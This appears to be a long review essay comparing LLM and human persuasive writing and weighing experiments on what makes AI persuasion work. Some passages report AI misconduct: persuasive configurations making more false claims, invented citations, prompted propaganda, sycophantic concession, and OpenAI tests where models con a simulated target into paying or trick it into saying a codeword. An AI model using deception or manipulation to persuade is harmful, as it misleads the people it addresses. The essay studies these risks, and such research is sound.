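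The analysis also seems to count each argument three times, once for each person who read it in Anthropic's experiment. Every word count in the paper is a multiple of three. "Suffering", for example, appears 111 times in Claude's arguments and 9 times in people's, which probably means 37 and 3 actual uses. "Love" appears 9 times in Claude's arguments and 30 times in people's. This triple counting makes the margins of error too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The gaps in reading level, vocabulary and total moral words are large enough to remain clear after correcting for this, but some finer results, such as Claude's greater use of words about care and sanctity, probably aren't.

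### Human texts and their LLM versions

People and LLMs may write differently partly because they choose different things to write about. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, reduced this problem by pairing each human text with LLM versions of it. They call the collection Persuaficial. Its English part starts from 1,500 persuasive texts by people, with 500 each from news articles, posts by diplomats and officials on X, and ChangeMyView. Four LLMs then produced four versions of each text:

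- a paraphrase with the same level of persuasion
- a rewrite with subtler persuasion that would be harder to detect
- a rewrite with stronger persuasion
- a new text written from a one-sentence summary of the original

The full collection has about 65,000 texts in six languages, including about 24,000 in English. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts and agreed that 88.2% were persuasive, followed the instructions and kept to the facts of the original. Most of the failures were small factual changes.

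The researchers used software to measure 196 features of the wording and grammar of each English text, and calculated an effect size for each feature:

*d* = average difference between the LLM and human versions / standard deviation of those differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, the LLM version scores higher in about 79% of pairs when *d* is 0.82 and about 92% when *d* is 1.41. These values aren't comparable with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference by how much the texts vary rather than by how much the differences vary.

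One of the largest differences was in the number of different content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) relative to the length of the text. The table shows *d* for this feature.

| Model | Paraphrase | Subtler | Stronger | From a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
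| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Not among its top five features |

The LLM versions also repeated fewer words and used fewer function words, such as "the", "of" and "that". A person might write "the reason that a lot of people don't give blood is that they're afraid of it", where an LLM would write "fear deters many potential donors". People used more inverted sentences, and the LLMs used more commas and dashes.

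Some differences depended on the task. When the LLMs strengthened the persuasion, they added comparatives and superlatives. When they made it subtler, they used "might" more often and tended to use plain statements rather than questions and exclamations. When they wrote from a summary, three of the four models used far more commands than people did (*d* of 0.89 to 1.25).

### Can software spot the persuasion?

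Modzelewski and colleagues also asked the same four LLMs whether each text was persuasive. This is a different task from telling whether an AI wrote it. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of texts called persuasive that really were) and recall (the share of persuasive texts that the detector found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 Mini, whose scores changed most between versions.

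| Source | Human texts | Paraphrase | Subtler | Stronger | From a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Officials' posts | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Averaged over all four detectors and all three sources, F1 was 20.4% lower for the subtler rewrites than for the human texts, but 5.3% higher for the stronger rewrites and 9.8% higher for the texts written from a summary. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. Persuasion is therefore easy to detect when an LLM writes it in its own way, but an LLM can hide it quite well when told to.

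The detectors weren't very good even on people's writing. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that labeled every text persuasive would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The four detectors did no better than this on people's ChangeMyView comments, with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.67. They did better on people's news texts, scoring 0.74 to 0.76.

### Trust, similarity and conflict

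In *I understand your perspective* (2025), Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska studied how persuasive messages treat the person they address, which vocabulary and grammar don't show. They had three 2023 models (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) reply to about 13,500 ChangeMyView posts on social and political subjects. Software then scored each reply on nine "social dimensions", such as trust, support, knowledge, conflict and similarity (shared interests or outlook).

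Nearly every LLM reply expressed trust, which was the second-rarest dimension in the human comments that had earned deltas. Compared with those comments, the LLM replies had about 6.5 times the odds of expressing support and twice the odds of expressing conflict, but 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge and 39% lower odds of expressing similarity. Knowledge and similarity were the two dimensions most associated with success among people. Human comments with deltas had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity than those without.

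The high trust scores of LLM replies may mostly reflect a polite stock phrase. The study defines trust as a willingness to rely on someone else's judgment, but its typical example, "I understand your perspective", doesn't imply that willingness. LLMs often follow such a phrase with "however", which would explain why their replies also scored high on conflict.

Crowdworkers still preferred the LLM replies. They compared 100 successful human comments with GPT-3.5's replies to the same posts, and in 83 cases the majority thought GPT-3.5's was more likely to change the poster's view. The preference was about as strong whether or not GPT-3.5's reply conveyed knowledge as well as trust, so neither knowledge nor trust explains it.

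*AI Argues Differently* (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) compared the same LLM replies with the most and least upvoted human comments on each post. Software for scoring argument quality rated the LLM replies as more effective, better justified and more openly respectful. People expressed more negative emotion, asked others to justify their views more often and referred more to other people.

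In one exchange about automation, a person cited the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930s prediction that people would need to work only 15 hours a week, and claimed that people now work longer hours than ever. GPT-3.5 argued that automation could create jobs "in industries that we can't even imagine yet". The software scored the person's reply 0.23 out of 1 for impact and GPT-3.5's reply 0.99. Readers might well disagree, since only the person named a specific prediction that hadn't come true. Such scores show that LLM replies look like textbook arguments, but they don't show that people find them better.

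### Everyday advice from chatbots and from Reddit

Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody asks them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) turned 40 popular Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered them in conversations with simulated users, who might ask for facts, vent or argue back. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labelled the persuasive techniques in the chatbots' replies, including its own, and in 372 of the most upvoted Reddit comments on the same posts.

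| Share of replies with | LLMs | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing (presenting facts in a particular light) | 34.3% | 4.9% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Reddit users appealed to negative emotions 10 percentage points more often than the LLMs did, and relied on the experience of non-experts 8 points more often. A few of them used threats, which the LLMs never did.

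The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any useful advice is persuasive if giving reasons counts as a persuasive technique, and nobody measured whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Chatbot replies also tend to be long, which leaves room for more techniques, while a top-voted Reddit comment can be a one-line joke. The mix of techniques is more informative than the total.

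That mix depended much more on the subject than on how the simulated users responded. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of LLM replies contained encouragement, and logical appeals were less common than on other subjects.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast in essays. People argued more from personal experience, while LLMs relied more on logic and statistics. Participants who used an LLM heavily also cited more statistics and expert opinions than those who wrote without one, so an LLM's style of argument can carry over into work people submit as their own.

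These results seem to conflict with the finding that LLM replies on ChangeMyView conveyed less knowledge than successful human comments. This may be partly because the ChangeMyView replies came from older models, from 2023. The measures also differ. For example, GPT-3.5's argument about future industries is a logical appeal but contains hardly any information.

### Are LLM messages more alike than human ones?

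Someone who reads a single message can't tell that other LLMs would have made the same argument, but someone who reads a whole debate might. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and LLMs on 195 questions from a *New York Times* series in which several writers answered each question. The 1,039 human essays had a median length of 352 words. Five LLMs from different companies each answered every question as many times as there were human writers, and the researchers took one representative main argument from each model.

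In the human essays, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% in the LLM essays. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping up basic hygiene without overdoing it, but only two of the nine human writers did. Other people wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

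An argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group, so the researchers calculated how many would be unique in samples of equal size. For an argument with *d* matches in a group of *n*, the chance that it has no match in a random sample of *m* is

C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose nine people answer a question, two of them make the same argument, and the other seven each make a different one. In a sample of five, each of the matching pair has a C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5 chance of looking unique. The other seven always look unique, so the unique rate is (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.89.

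The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates the difference between LLMs and ordinary people. A newspaper hosting a debate has good reason to invite writers who will say different things. The researchers also reduced each LLM's essays to one representative argument, which hides any unusual arguments among the rest.

A second comparison partly avoids both problems. In 16 debates, several people and all five LLMs had made the same main argument, and the researchers compared their reasons for it. Unique reasons made up 41.0% of those from people and 9.1% of those from LLMs. People tended to give specific cases, such as what Hurricane Sandy revealed about flood protection, while LLMs tended to use general principles and phrases like "research indicates".

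The LLM essays were also more alike in structure. They usually opened with their main claim, supported it and ended with a proposal. After a supporting paragraph, LLMs went straight to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who more often added further support. On questions with two clear sides, LLMs took strong positions in 63.4% of essays and people in 76.1%.

LLMs make more varied arguments when asked to, but they miss many that people make. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. Yet each model found only about half of the arguments that people had made. The five models together found 98% of the arguments made by more than one person, but only 68% of those made by just one.

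LLMs also resemble each other in their ChangeMyView replies. Dönmez and colleagues found that the argument-quality scores of two LLMs' replies to the same post had an average correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.25 for an LLM's reply and the most upvoted human reply. This is weaker evidence because the comparison doesn't include pairs of human replies to the same post, whose scores might also be only weakly correlated.

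A campaign that generates a hundred messages with one LLM may therefore get far fewer than a hundred arguments. Picking the best message would then help less, because the benefit depends on how much the messages differ in effect. Using an automatic judge to pick messages could reduce the variety further. All six judges that Kim and colleagues tested preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, though for one judge the preference among human essays could be due to chance. No human readers compared the same essays, so the common arguments may have been better.

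### Persuasive style or LLM style?

Many of these traits aren't specific to persuasion. Dönmez and colleagues cite research by Reinhart and others in which LLMs trained to follow instructions wrote in a dense style with many nouns, whatever the genre. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes several studies of other genres that found LLM writing less varied than human writing. In one, which covered 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. LLM stories also often repeat plot elements.

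Modzelewski and colleagues didn't try to separate the two kinds of trait, but their results allow a rough comparison. When LLMs paraphrased texts and were told to keep the level of persuasion the same, the variety of content words still rose by a *d* of 0.76 to 0.90. When they were told to make the texts more persuasive, it rose by 0.95 to 1.23. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from having an LLM write the text, and a smaller part from asking it to be more persuasive.

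Poungpeth and colleagues' audit allows a more direct comparison because they also ran their conversations with the chatbots instructed to be as persuasive as possible. Logical appeals, already common, rose by only 8 percentage points, to 77.4%. Framing rose by 18 points, and replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. Heavy use of logic thus looks like a general feature of chatbot replies, while framing and less encouragement to reflect are more likely to be features of a persuasive style.

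Neither study shows how people's writing changes when they try to persuade. A fuller test would have people and LLMs write both a neutral and a persuasive text on each topic. If LLMs used 10 more moral words in their persuasive texts than in their neutral ones, and people used 4 more, the difference of 6 would be due to how LLMs persuade, regardless of how many moral words they use in general.

### How prompts, length limits and models change the result

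Carrasco-Farré's finding that LLMs' arguments are harder to read than people's holds for three of Anthropic's four prompts. When the prompt had Claude play an expert in persuasion, its arguments were no harder to read than people's. Claude used more moral language than people did with all four prompts.

LLM persuasion is usually calm and logical, and often polite, but a user can change this default with a prompt. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models from 2024 and early 2025 to write propaganda articles supporting 1,000 statements. The models used name-calling, loaded language, and appeals to fear and national feeling. A detector classified 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. When the models were asked for ordinary articles on the same statements, the rates were 0%, 24.5% and 14.4%, respectively.

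Changing even one word in a prompt can change the style of an LLM's persuasive writing. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 LLMs to write messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the recipient was male or female. An LLM judge rated messages to women as more emotional, polite and affectionate, and messages to men as more direct and assertive. All 13 models showed this stereotyped pattern, and the gap was larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1. The researchers also made the sender's motive dishonest by replacing "because" with "pretending that". This tended to make messages more playful and emotional, though some models were unaffected.

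Text length can even reverse a finding about vocabulary. Modzelewski and colleagues found a more varied vocabulary in LLM texts, but Dönmez and colleagues found a less varied one. Both divided the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. A 50-word comment with 40 different words scores 0.80, while a 300-word reply with 150 different words scores 0.50, although its vocabulary is almost four times as large. In Persuaficial, the texts were of similar length, at 72 words for people and 65 to 87 for LLMs. The LLM replies on ChangeMyView could run to 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), while many human comments there are short. In the exchange about automation, the person's short reply scored 0.81 and GPT-3.5's longer one 0.49. Persuaficial is the fairer test of vocabulary, so LLMs probably do use more varied words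 in texts of equal length.

The prompt also affects how recognisable LLM writing is. Dönmez and colleagues' software used 301 measures of wording and grammar to tell LLM replies from human comments. It was 98.9% accurate when every LLM had received the same prompt. They then trained it on another collection, in which 27 models had continued texts from the first 30 words of a human version. Its accuracy on ChangeMyView comments fell to 87.9%, probably because the human openings had steered the LLMs toward a human style.

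How LLMs' persuasive writing differs from people's also depends on the model. In Poungpeth and colleagues' audit, Claude Sonnet 4 relied most on logic and evidence, while Qwen3 used more affirmation and positive emotion and came closest to the Reddit users' mix of techniques. In Persuaficial, Llama differed from people mainly in its longer sentences and more uniform sentence structure, while the other three models differed mainly in word choice.

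## Which features of LLM persuasion move people?

Comparing LLM messages with human ones can't show which features persuade people, because the two differ in many ways at once. For example, LLMs use more three-part lists than people do, and the newest ones persuade better than people in conversation, but they may persuade through something else, such as facts, while the lists make no difference or even put readers off. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, essays that LLMs had edited used more analytical wording, and heavy LLM users also argued more from statistics, so style and content changed together.

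To find out whether a feature persuades, researchers have to vary it deliberately, assign people to the versions at random and measure attitude change. Suppose a blood bank tests four versions of an appeal, with these invented effects on agreement, in points:

| | Without lists | With lists |
|---|---|---|
| Few facts | 4 | 4 |
| Many facts | 9 | 9 |

If people usually write the version with few facts and no lists, and LLMs usually write the one with many facts and lists, comparing the two would show a 5-point lead for LLMs but not whether the facts or the lists caused it. The other two versions show that the whole lead comes from the facts.

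Experiments rarely change one feature alone, because researchers usually change a feature by changing the LLM's instructions. An LLM told to use more facts may also write more or sound more confident. Random assignment then shows the effect of the instructions, but not which of the resulting changes caused it.

### Model size, training, prompts and personal details

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three UK experiments that varied several features of LLM persuasion. Nineteen LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues. The experiments collected 76,977 responses, which the abstract reports as the number of participants. Many people took part more than once, and the supplement lists 42,357 individuals.

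Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, which was usually around 8 to 10 points.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
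| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Training an open model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Having a second model pick the most promising reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o in conversation, instead of a 200-word message by GPT-4o | 2.94 |

The estimate for computing power comes from a straight line fitted to the results of 17 models:

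added effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power)

A hundredfold increase would therefore add about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues treat these versions as equal in size and attribute the gap to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. They conclude that post-training can easily outweigh size. The gap between the versions is about as large as the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase, but the interval for that estimate runs from about 2.1 to 4.3 points, so the results don't show that the update achieved more than such an increase would.

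Picking the most promising reply worked much better than imitation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the trained model chose the one it predicted would change the person's view most. With this selection, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. As with picking the best of five messages, the gain depends on how much the drafts differ. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained less because their drafts were more alike.

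Personal information helped little, whether the researchers put it in the prompt or used it in training. The estimated gain of 0.43 points is far more precise than the estimate from Salvi and colleagues' debates, where the corrected interval ranged from no benefit to a large one. Participants could describe themselves during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing about someone in advance. An LLM may gain more by asking questions and adapting to the answers.

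The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The information prompt produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Drawing out the other person's views before arguing and tying the position to that person's moral values have both worked for human campaigners, but here they did worse than the plain instruction. This may be because LLMs carry out these strategies badly. Chen and colleagues found that information prompts helped some models and hurt others.

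### Does every extra fact persuade?

The information prompt may work by raising information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

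These figures don't show that adding a claim adds 0.30 points, because the researchers randomized the prompts, and the number of claims changed along with whatever else the prompts affected. In the open models, having a second model pick the replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would be worth about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.32 points, so most of it must have come from something other than the number of claims, perhaps from better-chosen ones.

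The experiments with debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* support a similar conclusion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words. The limits on length and speed that eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. But the coached debaters matched the limited AI with fewer than five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase after coaching. They must have made up for making fewer claims in some other way.

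A more direct test is to remove the facts from the model's arguments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it, following one of eight randomly assigned sets of instructions. The table shows how far their confidence fell under six of them.

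| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. Its conversations averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the others. Without facts, GPT-4 was just as friendly, told more stories and appealed more to empathy, but the effect was about two-thirds smaller. Some of the remaining 3.8 points may be drift, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a second experiment among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues on the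 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which AI canvassers were much less persuasive when they couldn't use facts.

Costello and colleagues' instruction removed reasoning and sources along with facts, so their experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It could also reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions, so tone or framing may have had smaller effects that went undetected.

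The short replies are evidence against the idea that more facts are always better. They contained half as many words and a third fewer claims (17.7 against 26.2). If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the political experiments, the short replies should have done about 2.6 points worse. After adjustment for initial belief, they did 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 worse to 6.9 better. The 0.30 figure therefore doesn't seem to apply to conspiracy theories. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may be persuaded more by learning that a rod ran along its top edge than by 25 other facts.

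In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons worked nearly as well as a conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and 14.6 after the conversation. This fits the idea that relevance matters more than volume, though the message may have done slightly worse because participants couldn't get replies to their objections.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

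Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but the share was lower when models used the most persuasive prompt.

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | With other prompts |
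|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Other changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Having a second model pick replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

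The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

Falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than what makes these models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.1 405B told to make up information was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information prompt. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that, across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once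 the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

In the experiments with debaters, though, false claims had about the same association with persuasion as true ones. Participants also barely noticed the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If true and false claims work about equally well, lying gives a model no advantage, but a model that runs out of solid claims can add doubtful ones without becoming less persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models do this.

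Two political communication researchers warn that AI persuaders can spread inaccuracies unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in a Nature Asia news release on Lin and colleagues' election experiments, 2025).

### Information and action

Facts seem to do much less to make people act than to change their attitudes. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the information prompt raised support for a petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. But it raised the share of people who signed by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other prompts. Across the 15 conditions, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15).

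A second experiment compared eight strategies, all of which increased signing. Giving people information about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7 points.

The difference may be due to who responds. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. For example, someone who already believes in giving blood gains little from another fact about red cells, but might book an appointment if the chatbot asks which day suits them.

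### Persuasive to readers, weaker by the rules

A message can provide facts without arguing well. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' judgments of debates with the results under formal rules of argument. Thirteen computer science students and nine LLM systems held 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The systems were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three forms: the plain model, a team of copies that drafted and selected arguments, and a team that could also look up arguments in a database.

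Under the rules, each sentence counted as one of six moves, such as making a claim, asking why, or giving a reason. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The debate was a draw if neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person took part.

For the readers' ranking, crowdworkers made 9,702 comparisons between short excerpts from different debates, choosing the speaker with the more persuasive arguments. The researchers turned both sets of results into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater a strength θ such that

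chance that *i* beats *j* = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

A debater whose strength is 1 higher than an opponent's should win 73% of the time.

All nine LLM systems ranked above all thirteen students in the readers' judgments. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives six, but its table shows five.) The table below compares the plain models with the versions that had a team and a database. The researchers rescaled the strengths so that the lowest-ranked debater scores 0 and the highest-ranked scores 1.

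| Model | Readers: plain | Readers: team and database | Rules: plain | Rules: team and database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Grok 3 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The additions made all three models more persuasive to readers but less successful under the rules. Robinson and colleagues see this as evidence that LLMs are better at rhetoric than at logic.

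The evidence for that is thin. Under the rules, LLMs still had a better average rank than the students, 8 compared with about 14. The two rankings put 38% of pairs in opposite orders, a Kendall's tau of 0.24. With only 22 debaters, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in eight. The paper reports no significance tests, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the rankings is noise. Each student took part in only about six debates, so individual students' formal ranks are especially uncertain.

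The formal result also depends on how readily each LLM admits defeat, because each one judged for itself whether it had conceded or withdrawn its claim. An agreeable model could therefore lose a debate that a stubborn one would have drawn with the same arguments, and its sycophancy could be mistaken for bad logic. Mistral Medium's high scores are also hard to interpret, because it never debated a person. A neutral judge applying the same rules to every transcript would make the comparison much fairer.

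The students weren't experienced debaters, some were unsure what left-wing and right-wing positions were, and every debate covered the same topic. Better human debaters might have done well on both rankings. The readers' ranking measures perceived persuasiveness, while the rule-based ranking measures who kept defending a claim. Robinson and colleagues' results are a good reason not to take readers' preferences as proof of sound reasoning, but they don't show which debater would have changed more minds.

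### Fact-checks that scored worse and pleased readers more

Software's scores for persuasive techniques can also differ from readers' judgments. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts in Explaining Health Information* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,498 articles in which professional fact-checkers corrected false claims about COVID-19 with articles that GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B wrote about the same claims. The LLM articles scored lower on automated measures of evidence, credibility, forceful language, certainty and readability.

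Ninety-nine Americans then each compared five pairs of articles, without knowing that an LLM had written any of them. They found the LLM article more persuasive in 306 of 495 responses (61.8%) and the human article in 29.1%. The results were almost the same for clarity and for including the necessary information.

The automated analysis and the reader test may conflict partly because they used different articles. In the automated analysis, the human articles averaged 765 words and the LLM articles 335, and a longer article has more room for evidence. For the reader test, Zhou and colleagues used only human articles of 250 to 350 words. Professional fact-checkers may write short articles quickly or for simple claims, so these may not be their best work.

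Differences in the automated scores for evidence, credibility and forceful language also did not significantly predict which article in a pair readers found more persuasive. Readers tended to prefer LLM articles that referred less to authority, but this was the only significant result among 26 characteristics of readers and texts, and chance alone would produce about one.

Readers' own explanations are more informative. They said the LLM articles got to the point, used everyday words, stayed calm, and sounded professional and objective. They called some of the human articles rambling or angry. They also liked the LLMs' references to reputable sources, though Zhou and colleagues warn that some of those citations were wrong or invented.

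These were 2023 models, and the study measured only perceived persuasiveness. Nobody asked whether readers believed the false health claims less afterwards.

### Facts, clear writing or the look of expertise?

The strongest causal evidence is for facts and reasoning. Political conversations were more persuasive when the LLM was randomly assigned instructions to use more of them, and most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs disappeared when it was randomly assigned instructions to leave them out. Participants who became less sure of a conspiracy theory also mostly credited the AI's facts and logic. It is unclear whether the number of facts matters in itself or mainly raises the chance of including one that a particular person finds convincing. Researchers could test this by fixing the number of facts and varying how closely they address that person's reasons. The evidence for facts and reasoning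 applies to attitudes, and the petition experiments found no such advantage for behaviour.

There is much weaker evidence that clear writing changes attitudes. Readers in Zhou and colleagues' study praised clear writing, but none of these studies varied clarity while keeping the facts the same. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 lost most of its effect when it had no evidence to write about, which shows that fluent writing isn't enough. Clarity may matter mainly up to a point, which would fit the 2024 study of 24 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Larger models in that study seemed to write more persuasive messages because the messages were coherent and stayed on topic. GPT-4.5's donation appeals also raised more money than people's, despite being harder to read.

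Evidence is mixed on whether appearing expert makes an LLM more persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found in an experiment with 2,144 Americans that portraying ChatGPT as politically biased made it less able to correct misconceptions about economic policy. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that the AI's effect grew by about two points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust.

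Labelling a source as an expert doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive. Costello and colleagues describe an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. Gallegos and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for messages labelled as written by a policy expert. People may discount a source they think is biased without giving extra credit to one described as an expert.

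These experiments all changed what people believed about the source, but not how expert the text itself looked, which is what Zhou and colleagues' readers had noticed. Researchers could test the effect of looking expert by giving everyone the same facts in equally clear prose and adding a professional tone and named sources to half of the messages. If those messages changed more minds, looking expert would be persuasive in itself, and invented citations would be more dangerous than current evidence can show.

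## How should the persuasiveness of AI be measured, given these differences?

Tests of an AI's persuasiveness should measure changes in people's views, because neither people's ratings nor LLMs' scores reliably show whether a message changes minds. But tests on people are slow and expensive, and on some subjects they would be unethical, so AI developers also use ratings, LLM judges and simulated targets of persuasion. LLM scores can supplement a small set of human results, but they do little to reduce the amount of human testing needed unless they track those results closely.

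### OpenAI's tests

In early 2025, OpenAI published results from four persuasion tests. The table draws on the *o3-mini system card*, a report on that model's abilities and risks, and the *deep research system card*, which covers a research assistant.

| Test | Who judges or responds | A result |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | People rate each reply from 1 to 5 | o3-mini's replies reach the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies |
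| Political posts | People choose between posts by two models | o1 beats GPT-4o 53.3% of the time |
| MakeMePay | GPT-4o plays the target of a con artist | o3-mini without safety measures gets a payment in 79% of conversations |
| MakeMeSay | GPT-4o plays someone whom the model must trick into saying a codeword | o3-mini succeeds 62% of the time |

For the ChangeMyView test, OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, had its models reply to the same posts, and gathered 3,000 ratings. A model's percentile is the chance that a random reply by the model has a higher rating than a random reply by a person. The test measures perceived persuasiveness, though OpenAI describes it as measuring persuasiveness directly. The raters hadn't written the posts, and nobody asked them whether their own views had changed.

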